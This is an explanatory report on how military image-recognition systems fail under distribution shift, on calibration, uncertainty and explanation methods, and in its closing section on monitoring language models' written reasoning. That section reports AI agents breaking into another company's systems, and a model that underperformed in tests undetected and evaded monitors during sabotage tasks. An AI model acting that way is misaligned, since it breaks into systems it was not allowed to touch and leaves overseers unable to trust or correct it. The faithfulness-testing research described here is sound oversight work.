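The obvious fix is to train the system on pictures from the new place, but armies often do not have them. Civilian researchers can use MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 everyday photographs with 2.5 million labelled objects. Public collections of pictures of military equipment are much smaller. Governments and companies keep many of their pictures private, and pictures of the enemy's newest vehicles are scarce. Mine researchers mostly work with inert mines, scale models and 3D-printed copies, because access to real minefields is dangerous and restricted.

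An army with plenty of footage may still be unable to use it. Manson, who covers national security for Bloomberg, described Maven's early troubles in an interview with The Wire China. The team had access to several years of drone video, but it was sitting in old cupboards and did not work with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled footage inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Maven's early footage also came mostly from the Middle East, where American drones were flying, so the training data reflected conditions in the last war.

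European defence companies and research institutes have tried to fill the gap with a shared image collection called STORE, paid for by the European Defence Fund. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used part of it to test how well an army could detect and recognise targets with free models and civilian data. The test set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, recorded at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway, and shows people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles including T-72 tanks. Only the project's partners have the images, so no public model can have trained on them.

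The models only had to tell people from vehicles, and a tank counted the same as a van, so the task was easier than real target recognition. Even so, the best average precision was 29.3% over the whole set and 29.7% on the Norwegian ground-level videos. On a stricter measure, which also rewards tight boxes around objects, the best overall score was 15.9%. Several models scored above 50% on large objects by that measure, but none reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air, which is how a surveillance drone will often see a vehicle.

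The researchers also gave each model extra training on VisDrone, a collection of drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs. For one version of RT-DETR, the best-performing family of models, this raised average precision on the air-to-ground videos from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered it on the ground-level videos from 26.9% to 18.9%. This trade-off between viewpoints is roughly what one would expect if the model mostly learns the mix of pictures it gets.

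Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. That is very likely true, but their experiment cannot show how much it would help, because none of the models they compared had trained on the military data. Such a model might have scored 80%, or the hidden and distant vehicles in these videos might have kept it at 45%. For the same reason, the low score of 30% does not measure how much performance drops between a familiar place and a new one. The scoring was also a bit harsh in places, since some models lost credit for poor overlap when they drew a box around a tank without its gun barrel. All the aerial videos came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place.

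Counting frames also overstates a collection's variety. Frames from one video share the same vehicles, weather and ground, so 3,316 frames from 80 videos vary far less than 3,316 separate photographs would. Naval Aviation News (2026) describes a more systematic approach, a US Navy project that varies the targets and sensors to learn how an object's signature changes with its material and the weather, though someone still has to choose what to vary.

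### What synthetic pictures can add

A computer can render a T-72 in snow, at dusk, half behind a barn, from any angle, and it can label the picture perfectly because it put the tank there. Synthetic pictures can therefore supply combinations that a team knows about but cannot easily photograph. They can also stop a network from relying on a shortcut. The repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues made were partly synthetic, and they changed what the network relied on without anyone having to take new photographs. Liezenga and colleagues recommend synthetic data as a next step and cite earlier work in which it helped.

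A rendered picture cannot show what its makers do not know. If they don't know that the enemy has begun welding cages onto its tanks, the software will keep drawing tanks without cages. Renderings may also differ from real photographs in small ways, such as how light scatters in dust or how a cheap sensor blurs a moving object, and a model may learn to use those differences as a new shortcut. The makers must also decide how many tanks, tractors and empty fields to draw, so in effect they choose $P(x,y)$ themselves and can choose it wrongly.

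Synthetic images are better for training a model than for proving that the training worked. Doing well on rendered snow shows only that the model can handle images from a familiar source. Lekhak and colleagues therefore say that researchers should check the value of synthetic data on real images collected independently. Such images are scarce, but testing requires fewer of them than training does.

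### Project Maven's record

Maven is one of the few military recognition systems with a public record in several climates, though much of that record comes from one reporter. Many of its early trials took place on friendly territory. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a summer evening in 2020 at a US Army base in North Carolina, when the software picked out a target, a decommissioned tank, in satellite images and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed that it was right.

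According to figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the corps managed 84%. The comparison was valuable because, as Manson told The Wire China, the Maven team had long struggled to judge its algorithms without a human baseline. But it is only one comparison, and the result would depend on which objects the testers chose and how long the analysts had to look. Maven's supporters would add that the algorithms can search far more ground than any analyst, and that people can then check what the algorithms find.

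According to Manson, algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and could not pick out objects in snow. Manson gives that range for all the Ukrainian failures together, not for snow alone, and she does not separate the causes of the drops in either place. The green background and the snow are examples of covariate shift. The wrecked tanks were a different problem, because a detector trained only on pictures of intact tanks cannot learn to tell them from wrecked ones.

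The Ukrainian scores recovered after the Americans pointed satellites at the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms on the new images. Manson says that this took time, but gives no figure for how far the scores rose. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the corps was frequently passing suspected targets to the Ukrainians, 267 of them on its busiest day. That is good evidence that the system had become useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because people screened the algorithms' detections before passing them on, and the count leaves out both the false alarms they discarded and the targets nobody saw. The recovery also depended on the Russians leaving a long column of tanks in view of American satellites early in the war. An army cannot count on an enemy doing that, and it would need working algorithms on the first day.

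The Americans started earlier for a possible war over Taiwan, beginning a large effort in 2023 to photograph Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them. They have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the tracking of a ship. She also told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data.

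Recent official statements are of little help in checking that. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the NGA has introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" summarizing each model, and has accredited two models, one of them in Maven. But accreditation doesn't tell outsiders how accurate a model is. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official reports an 80% improvement in one year, but in the models' speed rather than their accuracy. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of how the Maven Smart System came about, leaves out details of the system because it is in operational use. Such secrecy is understandable, since an accuracy figure for each type of terrain would interest an enemy. But without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the figures from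 2024 are badly out of date, and they may well be, given how much image recognition has improved since.

*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, calls computer vision mature and says the remaining problem is adoption. It focuses on two uses, spotting changes against a known baseline and keeping track of objects such as vehicles and launchers. The claim is plausible for ground that American satellites photograph every week, because the old and new pictures come from nearly the same distribution, but less plausible for a country where nobody has yet collected a baseline. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point is more cautious, and writes that algorithms can outdo people at identifying objects at scale, though not necessarily in accuracy.

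## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A detector that does badly in a new place would be less dangerous if its confidence scores fell along with its accuracy, because users could ignore the low-scoring detections. In a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021, the scores apparently did not fall. An experimental target recognition program was right only about 25% of the time, but Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

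The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021) listed among the day's news on 13 December 2021. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, so the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defense One calls the change a "subtle tweak", but a missile seen from above looks rather different to a person too.

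The report does not specify the type of model, the kind of sensor, the number of images, or whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms. The 90% could be the average score, the share of answers with a high score, or an accuracy that the developers had measured earlier and expected to see again. The first reading seems the most natural, but with so few details the case is only an example of what can go wrong.

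### Why a score is not a probability

The formula that turns raw values into scores does not take into account how often the model is right. The raw values of 3, 1 and 0 gave truck a score of 0.84. If they all double to 6, 2 and 0, the answer is still truck, but the score rises to 0.98 without any new evidence about the vehicle.

Training tends to inflate scores in this way. The usual penalty for each training image is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the right label, so a score of 0.84 gives a penalty of 0.17 and a score of 0.98 gives a penalty of only 0.02. Once a model gets nearly all its training images right, larger raw values still reduce the penalty, but they also raise the scores of its wrong answers on new images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the scores from networks of that time had become less reliable even as the networks made fewer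 errors.

A photograph of a haystack can get a score close to 1 for "tank" if the model gives it a much higher raw value for "tank" than for "truck" or "bus".

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. In symbols, $P(\text{right}\mid\text{score}=s)=s$ for every score $s$.

A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by score, take the difference between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and average these differences, giving bins with more answers more weight:

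$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The table shows the calculation for an invented test with 1,000 answers.

| Scores | Answers | Average score | Share right | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
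| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.09, or 9 percentage points. If Simpson's 90% was the average confidence score for the same set of answers, of which 25% were right, the calibration error in the Air Force test was at least 65 points, however the answers are binned.

Scores can be well calibrated and still not be useful. The model in the table is right 75% of the time overall. If it gave every image a score of 0.75, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared models that combine optical and radar images of the ground, and found that some of the strongest existing ones were overconfident in cloudy areas. The paper's own model stayed close to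 calibrated there.

### Rescaling scores and combining models

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) explains, engineers divide the raw values by a constant $T$, the "temperature", before turning them into scores. To choose $T$, they run the finished model on labelled images it did not train on and find the value that makes the scores fit the results best. A temperature of 2 turns the inflated values 6, 2 and 0 back into 3, 1 and 0. Accuracy does not change, because the same label still has the highest raw value.

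This works if the images used to choose $T$ resemble the ones in the field. On a new front, the model may be far more overconfident than it was on those images, but $T$ stays at the value the engineers chose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. Rescaling also can't lower confidence below a certain point. The highest of three scores that add up to 1 is at least one third, so no temperature could bring a three-label model's confidence down to 25%, even if only 25% of its answers are right.

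An ensemble is a group of models trained separately, often on the same images but from different random starting weights. Engineers average the models' scores and treat disagreement as a warning. This assumes that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 20% of images. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on about one image in 3,000. But if all five learned to recognise tanks by the sand around them, they could be wrong together on as many as one image in five, with no disagreement. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, warn that models with the same data, design and training procedure can make the same errors after a shift.

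### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a check that raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. The simplest check raises the alarm when the model's highest score for any label is low. Another uses the list of several hundred or more numbers, called features, that a model computes from each image before it picks a label. The check averages the features of the training images for each label, then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. This approach assumes that the features of unfamiliar things are far from those of familiar ones.

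*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The researchers trained on two of the three types and measured how well each check picked out the third. They also tried dropout, which can stand in for an ensemble and takes less computing. It runs one model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much its scores vary.

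The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown ship gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure in the table is the best result among six models.

| Unknown ship | Image collection | Low top score | Dropout | Distance to nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
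| Tanker | FUSARShip | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

The distance check was good at picking out tankers in the first collection but slightly worse than guessing in the second, which comes from a different satellite with much coarser resolution. A navy that had tried it only on the first collection would have had no reason to expect the second result. Dropout was close to guessing throughout. Awais and colleagues expected that because they applied it only to the small last part of each model, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of fully separate models. The distance checks were also often close to guessing at finding ordinary mistakes among known ship types.

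Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the approach itself is flawed. A low top score indicates that the model is uncertain, but a model can be uncertain about familiar objects. A tank half hidden behind a barn can produce a low score even if the model trained on many tanks. Distance is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity, because features mostly capture what helped separate the training labels, and a new kind of vehicle may not differ from known ones in those respects. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and better estimates of the model's own uncertainty do not fix these problems.

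Almansour and Tonguz (2026) also tested checks on aerial photographs, in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three models to classify scenes from one public collection, then tested them on two independent collections, using only scene types the collections shared. On the harder one, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for ViT-B/16, a newer design.

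For ResNet-18 on the harder collection, six checks that judge one image at a time had AUROCs between 71% and 77%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the shifted images, they also wrongly flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the shifted images correctly, so using even a perfect check to reject them all would have discarded about five right answers for every wrong one.

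Tests on batches of images did better. They compare 16, 32 or 64 recent images with a reference collection and look for differences too large to be due to chance. Larger batches generally made detection more likely, though the Cramér–von Mises test detected this shift consistently with only 16 images, while others needed more. Almansour and Tonguz measured the computing time but not the time needed to collect the images, which could be the larger problem for a drone that passes over a target once.

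Batch tests work when much of the incoming data has changed. In Kwik's hypothetical case, where patterned clothing triggers false identifications, a few images of people in that clothing among thousands of ordinary images would hardly affect the statistics.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and attaches a guarantee. At a 90% setting, the set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe the most common version, which has four steps:

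1. Set aside some labelled images that the model did not train on, for example 300.
2. For each one, subtract the score of the right label from 1. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. Find the value that 90% of these results do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, list every label for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.8, which means every label with a score of at least 0.2.

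If the scores are 0.84 for truck, 0.11 for bus and 0.04 for tank, the prediction set contains only truck. If they are 0.55 for truck, 0.35 for tank and 0.10 for bus, the set contains both truck and tank, which is a useful warning of ambiguity before anyone fires.

The guarantee holds even for a badly overconfident model, because the threshold comes from the model's actual results. But the new images must come from the same distribution as those set aside. The 90% is also an average over all images. If 90% of images are clear and the rest are dusty, a system can reach 90% by covering 95% of the clear ones and only 45% of the dusty ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a similar mix of ordinary and distorted photographs. Standard conformal prediction met the 90% target overall but fell short on the images where the model was least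 reliable.

How far coverage can fall after a shift depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event $A$:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Let $A$ be the event that the set contains the right label, $P$ the distribution of the images set aside, and $Q$ the distribution in the field. If $P(A)$ is at least 0.9 and the distance is 0.3, then

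$$Q(A)\geq P(A)-D_{TV}(P,Q)\geq 0.9-0.3=0.6$$

Correia and Louizos prove this bound, and *C-GRPO* (2026) derives a similar one for language models. Coverage can actually fall to 60%. Suppose the sets cover exactly 90% of vehicles at home. In the field, a new kind of launcher replaces 30% of the vehicles, all from the 90% that the sets covered. The distance is then 0.3, and if the sets always miss the launcher, coverage is 60%.

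Coverage can also stay at 90% if the shift replaces easy images with other easy ones. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that total variation distance ignores where the distributions differ. A bigger practical problem is that nobody can compute the distance without knowing the field distribution. The distance between desert and snow images is probably close to 1, in which case the bound would guarantee no coverage.

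Correia and Louizos also set a 90% coverage target on ordinary photographs, then measured coverage on distorted ones in a test with 1,000 possible labels. Coverage averaged 78.7% with mild distortion, 58.7% with moderate distortion and 29.8% with severe distortion. The average set grew only from 2.7 labels to 3.3, so a user who judged the system by set size would have noticed little wrong. In a more natural test, on wildlife camera images, coverage was 79.6%.

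The correction they propose uses unlabelled images from the new setting to give some of the original images more weight. Its better version raised coverage under severe distortion to 84.0%, but the sets then contained 266 labels on average. Even with labelled images from the new setting, the sets needed about 339 labels to reach 90% coverage. Sets that large reflect the model's high uncertainty, but they do not help in choosing a target.

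*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee can also fail when only the proportions of the labels change. It proposes collecting a new set of labelled images for each setting. This restores the guarantee until the setting changes again, but someone has to determine what the new images show.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

For some purposes a commander only needs to know how accurate a detector is overall. The simplest way to estimate this without labels is to average the detector's scores, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. This assumes that the scores are still calibrated in the field. If Simpson's 90% was an average score, the estimate was off by 65 points.

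Zang and colleagues tried to do better with data from a radar at Yantai on the Chinese coast. They used 71 groups of data, each 65.5 seconds long, from three days in November 2022, in conditions from fairly calm to rough. The targets were passing cargo ships, two steel buoys and a simulated object whose echoes the team added. They trained eight detectors, each on one group, and tested each on the other 70. This gave 560 cases for comparing an estimated error rate with the true one.

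Estimates based on the average score were off by 32.2 percentage points when the task was to tell targets from sea clutter. For this figure, the team grouped cases by true error rate and weighted each group equally so that easy cases did not dominate. The estimates were worst when the detector was performing badly, which is when a crew would most need the warning. The team's best method was off by 2.2 points. With five labels instead of two, the average score was off by 38.3 points and the best method by 6.2.

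Their method assigns labels to the new echoes in the same proportions as in the training data, choosing the assignment that best fits the detector's scores. If 20% of the training echoes were targets, it labels 20% of the new echoes as targets. Each label that fits the scores poorly adds to the estimated error. The best version uses a threshold, which the team set on labelled data, to decide which fits are poor.

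For example, Awais and colleagues trained one of their models, Prithvi, on ship images from OpenSARShip, and it then labelled almost every ship in FUSARShip as cargo. Its accuracy was 64.5% because about 64.5% of those ships were cargo ships. Anyone who knew that share could have worked out, without looking at any labels, that roughly 35% of the answers were wrong. But cargo ships made up 73% of the training collection, and an estimate based on that figure would have put the error at only 27%.

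Zang and colleagues assume that these shares stay about the same between training and use. That is reasonable for a fixed radar watching the same buoys. In war, however, an enemy fleet may sail into view, and the method could then count correct detections as errors because targets make up a larger share than they did in training. Zang and colleagues also point out that some errors leave the shares unchanged. If a detector mistakes 50 tanks for trucks and 50 trucks for tanks, the total for each is still correct.

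### Attaching uncertainty to military data

In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Major Ayla Reed proposed that the US Department of Defense require a figure for uncertainty with every piece of information in its digital systems. The figure would accompany the data as metadata, so any program using the data could calculate the uncertainty of its own output. The requirement would also cover ordinary equipment, such as the reader that maintenance crews use to find faults in an F-16.

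For a result $y$ that depends on several independent measurements $x_i$, the standard formula for combining small uncertainties $u$ is

$$u(y)^2=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2u(x_i)^2$$

The partial derivative measures how strongly each measurement affects the result. For example, a target's position can be calculated by adding a measured offset to a drone's position. If the drone's position is uncertain by 3 metres and the offset by 4 metres, the target's position is uncertain by 5 metres.

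Commanders could use such figures to decide in advance what a machine may do alone. In Reed's example, a program matches sensor data to objects in space. Above 95% certainty, it updates the official catalogue automatically. Between 75% and 95%, it looks for a match in signals intelligence or sends the case to a person. Commanders could require more certainty for more serious actions. They could also see which input contributes the most uncertainty and send another sensor to look again.

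Reed acknowledges that the figures are costly to produce, that people may misread them, and that in a very complex system the combined uncertainty may grow until the final figure is useless. For instance, if a conclusion depends on ten independent pieces of information, each 95% certain, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. The pieces may not be independent, because one false report can affect both where a drone looks and how an analyst reads its video.

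The figures must also be right, and a learned model's score is often the least reliable of them. Under Reed's example thresholds, an answer with a score of 0.90 would sensibly go to a person or another source. But if some of the Air Force program's wrong answers had scored 0.96, they would have gone through automatically. It would help to attach a record of where, when and with which sensor someone last checked the scores against the truth. A user could then see that a 90% figure came from oblique views while the current image was taken from above.

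A few checks in the field can expose an accuracy figure that is badly wrong. If a program is right 25% of the time, a staff that verifies ten of its answers will almost certainly find five or fewer correct. A program that was right 90% of the time would do that badly in only about one in 600 sets of ten. Telling 80% from 90% takes about a hundred checks. Zang and colleagues note that uncooperative targets are difficult to verify in real time.

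## What does opacity hide, and can explanations reveal it?

Anyone who doubts a detector's score of 0.90 will want to know how the detector arrived at it. But most learned models are opaque, meaning that neither users nor developers can see how the model gets from an image to a label.

### Secrecy, lack of training and sheer size

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* draws on Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of opacity, which separates three causes. The first is secrecy. A contractor may withhold its code and training data from the army that buys the system, but a purchase contract can solve that. The second is that users often lack the training to understand what an engineer could, and the army can train them or send an engineer. The third is that some models are so large and complex that even the engineer cannot follow them.

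An army can inspect every weight in an image-recognition model and still not know why the model labeled a photograph as it did. Suppose the model has ten million weights and uses each in one multiplication. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 116 days to label a single photograph, and far longer with a real image network, which reuses most weights many times. That person would then have the label but no better idea of what in the photograph had produced it.

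*Practical Judgment* calls a system opaque in practice if people could understand it but it has too many parts to work through, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. It counts nearly all models trained on large datasets as both. Frequent retraining adds to the problem, because a team that retrains its model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. "In principle" may be too strong, since researchers can already trace some of what happens inside these models, but that doesn't help a commander who has to decide within hours.

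### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

A procedure can be perfectly transparent and still produce results that people would not guess from reading it. One simple procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, repeating until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and the number rises as high as 9,232.

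An opaque system can still be dependable. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, gives the example of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several aspects of close-range air combat, although some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque. He also gives the example of his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because Buddy knows there is food and wants to get it first. An animal psychologist would know more about why dogs sniff but would probably be worse at predicting what Buddy will do next.

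Opacity prevents people from predicting a system's behaviour by reasoning from a rule, such as the speed threshold of a ship's gun, to a whole class of inputs, including ones nobody has thought of. They can still predict it in other ways, such as by watching the system work. With a learned model, engineers usually have to run an image to find out what label it gets, and they may learn little from the result about the next image. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and its contractors, notes that small changes to an input may change the output chaotically, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee a model's behaviour.

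Opacity also slows diagnosis. After the drone in Kwik's hypothetical case misidentifies someone, its owners may have the image but not know what caused the error. If the image was unusual in eight respects, such as pattern, angle and light, any of 255 combinations of one or more of them could be responsible, and they have to find the right one by trial and error.

A system may also give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as identifying a tank by the sand around it. Anyone reading a hand-written rule about sand would notice the problem, but someone who sees only a learned model's answers would not, as long as the sand is there.

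### How explanation methods work

The most common explanation of an image model's answer is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the image that most affected it. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the raw value for a label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For a pixel with brightness $x_i$ and the label "tank", this is

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial z_{\text{tank}}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

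The software then colours the pixels with the largest values red. Grad-CAM, the most popular method, highlights larger regions of the image in a similar way. If the red lies on the sand instead of the tank, the model is probably using the sand as a shortcut.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affected the model's answer, but not how. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, with two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other that it is a transverse flute, but the two are very similar. Someone who saw only the first would probably have found it convincing.

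A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the opaque one, often only around a particular input. Engineers hide different parts of a photograph, run the opaque model on each altered version and fit a short formula to the scores. Suppose a detector gives a tank a score of 0.9 when both its turret and the sand behind it are visible, and 0.1 when either or both are hidden. The sum that fits these scores best is

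$$\text{score}\approx -0.1+0.4\,(\text{turret visible})+0.4\,(\text{sand visible})$$

where each bracket equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula reveals that the sand matters, which is useful. But it also predicts a score of 0.3 for a turret without sand, when the detector's real score is 0.1. An engineer who relied on it would overestimate how well the detector copes with snow.

Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few measurements. These can work well for tables of speeds, headings and radio emissions. For photographs, a readable model might classify an object as a tank if it has tracks, a turret and a long gun barrel. But a learned model usually has to find those features in the pixels first, so the system is still partly opaque.

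Researchers can also study a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. To find out whether a tank detector registers snow, they might record these numbers for 1,000 snowy images and 1,000 others and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. If it succeeds, the numbers contain information about snow, but the detector may not use it. To check, the researchers can remove the information and see whether the answer changes. If $h$ is the list of numbers for an image, and $v$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for snow, then

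$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

is the same list without its snow component. If the score for "tank" recovers when the rest of the model works from $h'$, snow was part of the trouble.

This tests a suspected cause much more directly than a heatmap does, but someone has to suspect snow first. Other methods search for meaningful directions without such a hint, and they can produce many thousands. People must then interpret these directions, and they could easily miss a patterned cloth seen from one angle.

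### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies in which people worked with saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared the maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. These add up to more than 47 because one study could find a benefit for some images and harm for others. The counts do not show how large each effect was.

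The maps were most useful for discovering that a model had learned the wrong thing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people recruited online studied a few images along with a model's answers, then predicted its answers to new ones. Müller also covers these experiments and points out that results on the same task varied with what people had to work out. The maps helped them notice a biased model and learn how a model told two very similar types of leaf apart, but did not help them see why a model kept misclassifying certain images. People shown uninformative highlights as a control predicted the model's answers worse than people shown no highlights.

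Whether explanations help also depends on the kind of fault. In work by Adebayo and colleagues that Müller reviews, people who saw saliency maps were less willing to recommend a model that relied on a spurious cue, though they did not reject it completely. When the errors came from wrong training labels, or from images unlike the training data, people tended to ignore the maps and rely on the model's predicted labels. The maps therefore did little to help with unfamiliar images, which an army faces on a new front.

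The evidence that explanations help is weaker for operators, who have to decide what is in an image, than for developers, who look for faults in the model. Experts who classified sonar images of mines were no more accurate with saliency maps than without them. In one medical study, maps led experts to see disease in normal images. Müller also found that people classifying images benefited only when the model was right, while people checking the model benefited mostly when it was wrong. A soldier approving targets is classifying images and most needs help when the model is wrong.

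Other studies found that explanations helped. In the two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defective electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Participants who saw a heatmap along with the model's score did better than those who saw only the score. A plausible reason is that both tasks involved finding a small flaw somewhere in a picture, and a heatmap can point to it. But one would expect that to help the sonar experts as well. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) found that explanations made people better at predicting a model's mistakes, and that without explanations people tended to assume the model was right.

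People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), an experiment with 136 participants, those who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the AI more tended to perform worse. Convincing explanations of wrong answers can make people rely on the AI too much. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong recommendations, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. An army that chose explanations by asking soldiers which ones they liked could end up with those that help them least.

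### A language model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second program can read this text for signs of trouble without needing a heatmap. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its program for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

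Monitoring of this kind works only if the text reflects what the model actually computed, a property that researchers call faithfulness. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it can fail, and each needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and produce reasons afterwards. Researchers can slip a hint into the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it.
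- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words themselves don't reflect it. Researchers can cut the text short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes as it should.
- The text may carry hidden content in its exact choice and order of words. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

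*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work showing that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but that study used only one type of hint on one set of exam questions.

Davies and Bearman found that, by mid-October 2026, none of the three leading developers had published results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The results they have published are mostly discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately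 underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. But OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and found that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Google DeepMind calls its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones but says the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although the scores are improving in its more powerful models. Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks without any written reasoning.

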